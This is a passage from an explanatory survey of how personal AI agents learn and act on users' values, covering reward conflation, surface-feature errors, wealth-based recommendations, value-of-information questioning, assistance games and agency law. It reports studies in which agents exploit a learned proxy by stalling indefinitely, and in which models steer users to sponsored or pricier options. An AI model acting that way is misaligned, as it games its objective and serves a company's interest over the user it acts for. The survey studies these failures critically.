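| Plans for ever | −1 | 1 |
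| Never starts planning | 0 | 0 |

Planning for ever scores best under the proxy. The holiday has a proxy score of 20, but taking it means returning to about 50 weeks that score nothing, while another week of planning scores a point immediately. Planning for ever would still score best with any proxy score above about 0.39 for a planning week. The user gets −1 every week, the lowest possible average, which Marklund and colleagues call severe misalignment.

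The mistaken proxy rewards the agent again for every week of planning. Potential-based reward shaping doesn't cause this problem, because it subtracts the reward for an intermediate state when the person leaves that state.

### The degree of conflation

Marklund and colleagues measure how far a proxy confuses means with ends by comparing reward with value in a technical sense. The value of a state, $V_*$, is the total future reward a person can expect from that state by acting in the best way, counted relative to the long-run average. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

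$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number $c$, some number $k$, and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for changes of scale and starting point, which don't affect choices. The degree of conflation is $\beta$. If it is close to 0, the proxy is nearly the true reward function. If it is 1, the proxy treats value as if it were reward.

| | Ordinary week | Planning | Holiday |
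|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, $r$ | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, $V_*$, with an ordinary week set to 0 | 0 | 18.27 | 19.63 |
| Proxy with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.93 | 19.96 |

Planning has a high value because a holiday follows it. A proxy that mixes in 10% of this value gives planning 0.93 points, which is enough to make the agent plan for ever. The agent starts to plan for ever when the proxy mixes in about 7%.

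The paper's first theorem generalises this result to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If the reward at the goal, $M$, is large enough and the weekly chance of starting towards it, $\epsilon$, is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1. For a minimum of 10%, the proof uses an $M$ above 900 and an $\epsilon$ below 1/30. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the holiday example needs an $M$ of only 20.

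Calling the conflation "slight" is somewhat misleading, because an unpleasant state must still score higher than ordinary life under the proxy. An agent certain that the user dislikes planning would avoid the trap, but one that learns only from choices may well get this wrong, and the paper's other two theorems explain why.

### How an agent learns the wrong reward

In a common method of reward learning, people compare short sequences of events. The method assumes that they prefer the sequence with the most reward in it. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also consider where a sequence ends. Under their model, the appeal of a sequence $h$ is the value of its last state plus the reward from every state before it:

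$$A(h) = V_*(s_{\text{last}}) + \sum_{s \text{ before last}} r(s)$$

A person chooses $h$ over another sequence $h'$ with probability $\sigma\big(A(h) - A(h')\big)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in score into a probability.

Suppose the user compares an ordinary week that leads to planning with one that leads to another ordinary week. Both start the same way, so the reward for the start cancels out. The user prefers the first because a holiday follows the planning. The learning method has no term for what comes later, so it attributes the preference to planning itself.

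The second theorem proves that the learned reward function then equals the value function plus a constant, which means complete conflation. It assumes unlimited data, comparisons of single steps from the same starting state, and enough comparisons to link all the states. The third theorem applies this to the three-state example and proves that the agent will stay at the intermediate state for ever whenever

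$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

If the chance of starting to plan is 1 in 50, the agent would never book a holiday worth more than about 1.02 points. Planning subtracts 1 point, so this rules out almost every holiday worth taking.

When people compare longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues still expect severe misalignment in this case, but their theorems about the agent's behavior cover only their three-state example. They also admit that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation. They expect the problem to arise where people can't reach the rewarding state often but can easily return to an unpleasant state that leads to it.

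Some experiments have produced this behaviour. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a system learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward function. It had to use a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An agent that values these short exercises for their own sake might repeat them endlessly, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

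Many of a personal agent's tasks don't have this structure. Booking one dinner doesn't make the next impossible for a year, so there is little to gain from stalling. House-hunting, dating and looking for a job are closer to the example, because the search is tedious and success ends it.

### Values and surface features

An agent may also confuse what a user values with something that happens to accompany it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. A healthcare assistant could learn to look for doctors who explain things well, or to recommend only family doctors.

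The benchmark tests language models on this. It gives each model 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user has made between AI tools. The user always chose the tool that combines one particular value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language, over a tool that combines another value with the opposite feature, such as justice with informal language. The test question swaps the features, so the model must predict whether the user would pick the tool that combines avoiding harm with informal language or the one that combines justice with formal language.

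Nine models followed the deeper value in only 30% of about 105,000 answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate, at 40%, and GPT-4.1 mini the lowest, at 23%. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

More examples made almost no difference, as we would expect, because every example fits both explanations equally well, like the repeated restaurant bookings. A model with no bias either way would follow the value half the time, so the 30% shows that the models favor surface features when the evidence fits both explanations.

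That assumption isn't always wrong. Someone who has picked a formal tool 40 times may simply like formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. Values and surface features also rarely coincide perfectly in real life. The researchers ran three studies to check their materials with people, but none gave people the test itself, so we don't know whether humans would do better than the models. When people were told which value a user preferred, they picked the matching tool 91% of the time. Language models also did well on this easier task, which suggests that much of their difficulty is in working out which value explains the choices.

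The nine models come from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, all now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published results for newer models.

### Telling an agent what the user values

A user could avoid some of these errors by stating their values, but the agent must still turn them into actions. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this with four web agents, running on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator. The agents carried out 14 tasks on copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and property websites. In most runs, the instructions named one of six values, such as frugality or tradition, or one of six narrower preferences, such as vegan food. In the rest, they named neither. The researchers analysed the 427 runs (about 76%) in which the agent reached the final page.

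The stated values affected what the agents chose. Agents acting for someone who valued universalism (concern for all people and nature) picked organic products, and those acting for someone who valued tradition looked for family-owned businesses. But some agents mentioned the value and then ignored it. One planned to find a long-established café, but filtered the results by star rating and took the first one.

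When an agent was buying headphones for a frugal user, it consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without one cost less. The agent was apparently looking for badges, which often accompany low prices, instead of the low prices themselves. GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps to complete a task for a user with a stated value when the page had badges and other promotions, compared with 5.9 when it didn't. Claude and DeepSeek also took far fewer steps, while the drop for Operator was too small to rule out chance. Only six of the 14 tasks had promotions, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the drop, although the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the type of task.

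Runs that matched the stated value took more steps than runs that contradicted it. The paper reports this as a medium-to-large effect that accounts for 13% of the variation ($\eta^2 = 0.13$). The 13% is probably a mistake, because the reported test statistic, $F(2, 424) = 6.53$, implies only 3%. A longer search may help a little, but the study gives little reason to think it would fix the problem.

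When the instructions didn't mention a value, the agents tended to choose cheap and highly rated products. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40% available. These choices would suit many people, but for a user who cares about quality they reflect another wrong estimate, which comes from the model rather than from anything the user did.

### Recommendations that depend on wealth

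Agents with access to personal data don't treat every user as thrifty. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments with 13 models acting as shopping agents for 32 invented users. The users differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and half were rich. The users made identically worded requests for flights, health insurance or graduate programmes, and each agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Depending on the experiment, the agent could look up a profile of the user, read ten emails, or see no personal data.

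Eight models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every category with enough valid results. When the agents could look up the full profile, the average gaps included the following:

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

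When the agents couldn't see the user's financial details, the gap almost disappeared. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from $198 to $4 on flights. Hiding other details often left the gap unchanged or made it larger. The agents could also infer wealth from emails about matters such as tax. The gap for Claude Opus 4.8 was $59 when it had access to the whole inbox and $248 when it could open only two emails, perhaps because it then had little other information.

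These gaps don't prove that the agents harmed anyone, because rich people may on average prefer more comfortable flights. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the more expensive recommendations made users worse off. When users stated no preference about price, agents that knew about them recommended flights 36 percentile points higher in the price ranking to rich users, but barely changed their recommendations to poor users. The researchers see this as selling more to people who can afford it. Another possible explanation is that the agents already recommended cheap flights by default, so they had little room to recommend cheaper ones to poor users.

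The case is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight, which cost $91. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). Gemini's $208 gap is hard to reconcile with the request, even though each average covers five recommendations, which could include the cheapest flight and some more expensive alternatives. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the model may take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest flight that someone like this user would accept.

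### Mistake or conflict of interest?

Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour "adversarial delegation". In their experiments, the agent inferred that the user was rich and wrongly concluded that the user wanted to spend more. Nobody paid the agent to sell expensive flights, so despite the name, this differs from a conflict of interest, in which the company behind an agent gains from a choice that is worse for the user.

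*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models under such a conflict. The instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

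A better estimate of the user's values would do little to solve this problem, since the models already had enough information to identify the cheaper flight as better for the user. More information about the user can even make the problem worse. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. A charitable explanation is that the models weighed the cost to the user, which matters less to someone rich, against the benefit to the company.

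The two problems also need different remedies. More evidence or a clearer instruction may correct a mistaken inference. For conflicts of interest, *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a legal duty of loyalty, which would require companies to act in users' best interests within the task. One of its examples is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping. According to the paper, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. This gives grounds for concern but doesn't show that the agent favours Amazon's products.

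A conflict of interest can also cause a wrong estimate. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies shopping agents whose questions favour a sponsored product. Suppose a platform earns more from a camera with a long battery life. Its agent asks whether battery life matters, and the user truthfully says yes. The agent never asks about weight, which matters more to the user. The program that makes the final recommendation may have no information about the sponsorship and apply the user's answers correctly, yet still pick the wrong camera. The study used simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how often real platforms do this.

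### When ambiguity does no harm

A wrong estimate does the user no harm if it still leads to the right action. This happens whenever the usual restaurant has a free table. In the holiday example, a proxy that gives planning 0.3 points is wrong by 1.3 points, but the agent still books the holiday after a week.

The estimates don't have to agree exactly either. If the true reward function is one of the candidates $R_i$, the regret from an action $a$ is at most

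$$\max_i \Big(\max_{a'} R_i(a') - R_i(a)\Big)$$

The agent can calculate this without knowing which candidate is true. Suppose that tomorrow, besides the £18 table 40 minutes away and the £45 table five minutes away, there is a £19 table six minutes away. It costs £1 more than the cheapest table and is a minute further than the nearest, so booking it loses the user at most one point under either estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann's lower bound on regret covers the opposite extreme, where the negative of every candidate also fits and no action is safe under all of them.

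This reasoning fails if the true reward function isn't among the candidates. If the user goes to the usual restaurant because the whole team goes there, the £19 table may be no use. An agent that considers only a few similar estimates will often find that they agree, so it may be too confident.

Users can also limit the damage by narrowing the options. When users in Priyanshu and colleagues' study asked for a flight under $200, the gap between rich and poor users almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cheapest flight cost $91, so an agent that respected the limit could overspend by at most $109, whatever it believed about the user's wealth.

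## When should an agent ask, and what should it ask?

Sometimes no available action is good under every estimate of what the user wants. The agent can then ask, but questions take up the time and attention that the user hoped to save by having an agent. It therefore needs a way to judge whether an answer would help enough to justify the interruption.

### The value of an answer

Suppose a user asks for a flight home this weekend, and the tickets are non-refundable. The agent is 80% confident that the user wants to fly on Friday evening rather than Saturday morning. The right flight is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong one −30. If the agent books Friday without asking, the expected value is

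$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-30) = 2$$

If the agent asks first and the user answers correctly, it books the right flight and the user gets 10 points. That is 8 more than the expected score from booking without asking, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than 8 points. If the agent is 98% confident, booking without asking yields 9.2 points on average, and asking is worthwhile only if the inconvenience is less than 0.8.

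This difference is the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents that run on language models. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability the agent gives to an estimate $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ is what action $a$ is worth when $\theta$ is true, the value of acting now is

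$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

and the value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $b_y$ stands for the agent's beliefs after the answer $y$. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of each question. It asks the question with the highest result if that is above zero, and otherwise acts.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the user misreads the question one time in 20. An agent that starts out 80% confident in Friday will follow the answer and be right 95% of the time, so the misreadings lower the value of asking from 8 points to 6. An agent that starts out 98% confident will still think Friday more probable (72%) after the user answers "Saturday". If it has to buy one of the two tickets, it will buy Friday's whatever the user answers, so asking has no value.

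Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. If asking a question loses 2 points, the right threshold for the flight is 95%. If the wrong flight scored only −2 because it was easy to change, the right threshold would be about 83%, so a designer would have to tune the threshold for each task. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on several tasks, including a game that mixes guessing animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing diseases, worth 10. Their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

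It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.2 points per question, it averaged −0.96 in the guessing game, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The model probably overestimated how informative the answers would be.

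### When the confidence is an assumption

The calculation takes the 80% as given. But suppose the Friday flight was also the cheapest on every past trip. The user may want to get home early or to save money, and this weekend the Saturday flight is cheaper. As with the restaurant bookings, no number of such trips can show which estimate is right, so the odds between them are still those the designer chose at the start.

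One designer might start the agent with an 80% probability that the person wants to get home early, and another might start it with 98%. If asking a question loses the agent 2 points, the first agent asks and the second doesn't, although both have seen the same bookings. If 80% is the right probability, the second agent earns an average of 2 points, when it would have earned 8 by asking.

A designer can partly guard against this by checking how probable the evidence is under each estimate. If it is about equally probable under all of them, the agent's confidence comes from its starting point, and it should try others. For the flight, asking at a cost of 2 is right whenever the probability of Friday is between 5% and 95%, so an agent with no good reason for its 98% should usually ask.

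Language models can supply the probabilities, but we need to know whether they are calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases. The researchers had a record of the correct answers for both tasks. No such record exists for a user's values, so a designer would have to ask at least some users to find out when an agent doesn't need to ask.

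Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that a trustworthy prior may not be available. Their agent has a language model propose several things the user might mean, then score how well each fits the conversation. This makes the value-of-information calculation possible in ordinary language, but the prior assumptions are now inside the model, where they are harder to inspect.

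### Choosing the question

A useful question presents a case for which the remaining estimates predict different answers, as the counterfactual questions in the bargaining game did. In the restaurant example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.625 to cheap meals and 0.375 to short trips. Suppose the user's answers match their preference 90% of the time when the options differ clearly, but only 55% when they are nearly tied. The table measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

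| Which would you choose? | Agent's uncertainty about the answer | Part due to the user's own wavering | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual restaurant or the grand one | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| £18 and 40 minutes away, or £45 and 5 minutes away | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| £23 and 13 minutes away, or £24 and 12 minutes away | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The information gained is the first number minus the second:

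$$I(q) = H(y) - \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,H(y \mid \theta)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, and $H(y \mid \theta)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what the user wanted. The agent is least able to predict the answer to the last question because the user hardly cares, so the answer would tell it almost nothing. For this reason, *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends choosing a robot's questions by information gain. In simulations, robots learned faster this way than with volume removal, a popular method of choosing questions to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, which doesn't tend to produce easy questions.

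Information doesn't always help an agent decide. If the agent has no idea whether the user prefers a window seat, a clear answer would provide one bit of information, twice as much as the best question in the table. But if neither restaurant lets guests choose their seats, the answer wouldn't help the agent decide between them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to methods that choose questions by information gain alone.

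Calculating the value of information avoids this mistake. If a pound and a minute each count as one point, an agent that doesn't ask will book the £18 table and run a 37.5% risk of losing 35 points. A reliable answer is therefore worth about 13 points, and an answer that is right nine times out of ten is worth about 10. If the £19 table six minutes away is also available, even a perfect answer would save only one point, although the agent knows no more about the user than before. If asking a question loses 2 points, the agent should stop asking and book that table. When the same action is best under all the remaining estimates, a further answer is worth nothing for this decision.

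It may be worth something later, however. A user who eats out every week could benefit from one answer on many evenings, and a calculation that counts only tomorrow's dinner would leave out that benefit. Looking only one question ahead can also lead an agent not to ask when it should. Suppose the agent knows neither the day nor the airport for the flight home, so four tickets are equally likely to be right. Buying nothing scores 0 points, and buying a ticket at random has an expected value of −20. After one answer, two tickets remain and buying either has an expected value of −10, so the agent would still buy nothing and each question appears worthless. Two answers would identify the right ticket and earn 10 points, so the agent should ask about the day and the airport in one message.

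### The cost of asking, and of being corrected

Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience interruptions. Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research from 2004 in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on its timing, and a 2008 study that measured how much effort people need to recover from a badly timed one. A question about the airport may barely disturb a user who is still typing the request, but disturb them much more an hour later in a meeting. Questions can also intrude on privacy, for example if the agent asks why the user wants a hotel near a hospital. Dong and colleagues recommend that users always be able to refuse to answer.

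An agent can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. Suppose the tickets are refundable, a question costs 2 points, and a correction costs 1. Asking first yields 8. Booking Friday at 80% confidence yields 10 points if it is right and 9 after a correction if it is wrong:

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 9 = 9.8$$

So the agent should book. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, makes this comparison. It estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, including what the agent would learn from a correction, and chooses the option with the higher value.

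The calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake. If the user notices only half the time, and an unnoticed wrong flight loses 30 points, booking first yields 5.9 points and the agent should ask. In this example, booking first is the better policy only if the user catches at least 77% of wrong bookings. A user who delegated the booking to avoid thinking about it may not check that often.

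### Comparisons, plain language and the meaning of values

Comparisons such as those in the table are easy to answer and fit simple mathematical models, but each gives the agent at most one bit of information. People can express much more in a sentence. "The bistro, unless my mother is coming, in which case somewhere quiet" states two preferences and when each applies, and an agent might need many comparisons to learn the same thing.

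LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires natural language. LaCroix compares value alignment to principal-agent problems, in which one party acts for another and may have different aims. LaCroix holds that both are mainly problems of unequal information, and that complex cases need a correspondingly rich way to transfer information. Language is uniquely rich because people can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of messages.

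The argument is more convincing for open-ended tasks than for choosing between two restaurants, where a single comparison may be enough. The agent also has to interpret what the person says, such as whether "somewhere quiet" means a place with few guests or one without music. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because it can't add up the value of every possible sentence. REVOIR allows free answers and simulates a sample of them.

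Words for values are especially hard to interpret. Suppose a user keeps driving on a fast road when a slower, quieter one is available. The agent may infer that the user gives safety little weight, but perhaps the user thinks the fast road is nearly as safe. If the fast road is one point better for speed and $s$ points worse for safety, and $w$ is the weight on safety, its overall advantage is

$$(1 - w) - ws$$

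With $w = 0.2$ and $s = 2$, the advantage is 0.4. With $w = 0.4$ and $s = 0.5$, it is also 0.4, so both drivers choose the fast road equally often.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations with two kinds of question. "Which of these is safer?" is about what the driver means by safety, and "Which do you prefer?" is about how much safety matters to the driver. The paper's model uses the logistic function, so over many similar pairs of roads, a driver with $s = 2$ would call the quiet road safer about 88% of the time, and a driver with $s = 0.5$ only about 62%. Once the agent knows $s$, it can estimate the weight $w$ from the driver's choices.

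The method assumes that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. It can then pool everyone's answers about meaning and group people with similar weights. The tests used simulated firefighters, who balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and simulated drivers, who balance reaching their destination against safety and comfort. For new pairs of options, the method predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an existing method that doesn't ask separately about meaning. The gain was larger for what the drivers meant by safety, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 88.3%.

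These simulated people were all designed to share the same meanings, so the tests don't show what happens when a user means something unusual by "safety". Each firefighter also answered about 300 comparisons before the agent started learning to act, which no real user would tolerate. With pooling, the agent could ask each new user fewer questions about meaning, but it would still have to learn that user's weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights are harder to learn in a simulation based on Shanghai's roads, because the values there are correlated. The usual restaurant posed the same problem, since it was both cheap and close and the agent couldn't tell which mattered.

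### Assistance games

So far the agent has had a special rule for asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a person and a robot in which asking can result from ordinary planning. It is now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences $\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, while the robot has only a prior over it. Each sees what the other does.

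The robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences rather than copy them. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get them coffee, not to drink some itself. Its reward depends on preferences it can't see, so learning about them helps it earn more. It may therefore ask what a button on the coffee machine does, just as it would fetch a cup, because both can increase its reward.

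The person has a reason to teach as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.55 points to the person and a staple 0.45. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1, but initially considers every split equally probable. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, for 1.1 points. But the robot would take this as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more paperclips, worth 49.5. If the person instead makes one of each, for 1 point, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.1 points in the first step and gains 0.5 in the second.

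An agent can misread its user's behaviour if it assumes the user doesn't know it is watching. A user who knows that the agent is learning may book an unusual restaurant to show it a preference, and an agent that expects only ordinary bookings would not learn that preference.

Finding the best plan for both players reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the planner can't see part of the situation. The robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. This problem is much easier to solve than a general game with hidden information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it may still be very hard.

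For years researchers solved only small examples, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. With a standard trial-and-error method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

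With a simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the partner had to place or break 179 blocks instead of 245. Human players also needed fewer actions with its help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others.

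The assistant could move, place blocks, break them or wait, but it couldn't ask a question in words. The experiment shows that an agent can plan under great uncertainty about a person's goal and learn from corrections, but not that it will ask good questions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to language models, with chat messages as the moves in the game.

REVOIR applies the same framework to conversation, without the training. On a test of household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Extra answers shouldn't leave an agent less informed, so some of the improvement probably comes from how REVOIR chooses its actions. It generates several possible actions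 and scores each against what the user might want.

### Caution instead of questions

When the user is asleep or can't be reached, the agent needs some other way to handle ambiguity. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes treating a stated goal as evidence about the true one, rather than as the goal itself. The method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind. In a common form,

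$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta G(\tilde r,\, r^*)}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the stated reward function, $r^*$ is the true one, and $G$ is how well behaviour based on $\tilde r$ scores under $r^*$ in those situations.

The paper's example is a robot that Alice programs to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its training map has no lava, so her reward function works equally well there whether lava is harmless or terrible. When lava appears on a new map, the robot therefore treats both as possible, and if it plans cautiously, it goes round the lava. This worked even when Alice had given the robot no label for lava and it had to recognise unfamiliar terrain from raw observations.

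*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as choosing the action with the best worst case. Suppose a user who has only ever compared direct flights asks for the cheapest flight. The agent finds a direct flight for £70 and one for £40 with a night at an airport. It estimates a 90% chance that the user wouldn't mind the night, a 5% chance that they would dislike it as much as paying an extra £50, and a 5% chance that they would dislike it as much as paying an extra £200. Including the user's possible dislike of the night, the £40 flight has an expected cost of £52.50, so an agent that maximises expected value books it. Its worst-case cost is £240, so a cautious agent books the direct flight. If the user wouldn't have minded the night, they pay £30 more than they needed to.

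That caution could leave a frequent traveler worse off many times, when a single question would have settled the matter. An agent that always guards against the worst case might also never try a new restaurant. The approach makes most sense when the possible harm is large and an acceptable alternative exists. It also needs a prior over the true reward functions, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out, and knowledge of the other instructions the designer could have given. If the possible reward functions don't include one that heavily penalizes lava, the robot will walk into the lava.

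### Where the calculation can fail

A question can also mislead the agent if its list of estimates leaves out the right one. If the user goes to the usual restaurant because the whole team goes there on Fridays, an agent that asks "cheap or close?" will become confident in one of two wrong explanations. Adding "or is it something else?" takes little effort and lets the user correct the list.

The agent also needs a model of how the person behaves, and a wrong one can make its help harmful. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying restaurants in a new city. In simulations, assistance reduced regret for most of these learners when the assistant modeled them as learning. When it modeled them as already knowing what they liked and making only occasional mistakes, the result could be worse than no help. Asking wouldn't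 necessarily fix this, since a newcomer can't say which restaurant they like best before trying them.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a related problem in Minecraft. Simulated people who pursued the goal almost perfectly predicted real players' actions poorly and built much faster than they did. Models trained to copy real players predicted their moves well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with a combination of the two. The researchers had recorded only five people for this purpose, and all five could see a plan of the house, whereas a personal agent's users rarely have such a clear picture of what they want.

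Choosing a question also takes computation. Suppose an agent considers five questions with four possible answers each, and ten estimates of what the user wants. Under Dong and colleagues' method, the language model has to make 50 predictions, one for the user's reply to each question under each estimate, and revise its beliefs after each of the 20 possible answers. Looking ahead to a second question would add about 400 revisions. This may be reasonable before buying a house, but for a restaurant booking it could take longer than the user would take to reply. REVOIR limits the computation by looking only one step ahead and sampling a few possibilities, so it sometimes misses questions that are useful only in combination.

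### How the law treats unclear instructions

Agency law sets out what people may do when they act for others on incomplete instructions. An agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. Under the American rule in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct authorise, and whatever is needed to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duties to the principal.

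So an agent who knows that "the usual" means the bistro must book the bistro, even if most people would think it meant somewhere else. When the agent doesn't know what the phrase means, a reasonable person's reading of it serves as a prior. That reading is also a normative assumption, but a public one that the parties can argue about in court.

*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, rather than a substitute who decides what would be best for them. The principal can give new instructions along the way, and the agent has to follow the principal's present wishes. By this standard, a personal agent shouldn't keep booking window seats for a traveller who now prefers the aisle, or overrule a usually thrifty user who wants to go to a steakhouse for a birthday.

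*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has to send a document overnight. If the principal hasn't named a courier, the agent may choose one. If the principal allows up to \$100 for delivery by 10 a.m., the agent may reasonably pay \$95 for a courier who seems more reliable than a \$75 alternative. But an agent who spends \$150 has exceeded their authority and may have to pay the extra \$50.

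The quoted rule sets no level of doubt at which an agent must ask, but its standard of reasonableness seems to imply something close to a value-of-information test. An agent who sees two likely meanings and makes an expensive guess, when it would be easy to phone the principal, would have trouble defending that guess as reasonable. An agent who can't reach the principal before the last collection has a better excuse.

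The law is stricter about the duty of loyalty. An agent who wants to do something that would otherwise breach it, such as taking a commission from the seller, needs the principal's consent to that specific act or type of act. DeMott explains that the agent must also disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgement. Being 98% sure that the principal would agree is not enough, although the flight calculation would often favour going ahead without asking at that level.

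Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, recommend using these rules as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet when designing software. They argue against applying the rules to software directly. One reason is that the law disciplines human agents through penalties. A courier's customer-service clerk or a personal assistant who might have to pay the \$50 has a reason to phone first, but an AI agent has no money to lose. It will take the user's loss into account only if its designer includes it in the calculation, and a designer who scores a wrong flight at −3 instead of −30 will get an agent that rarely asks.

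## How well do present agents know when to ask?

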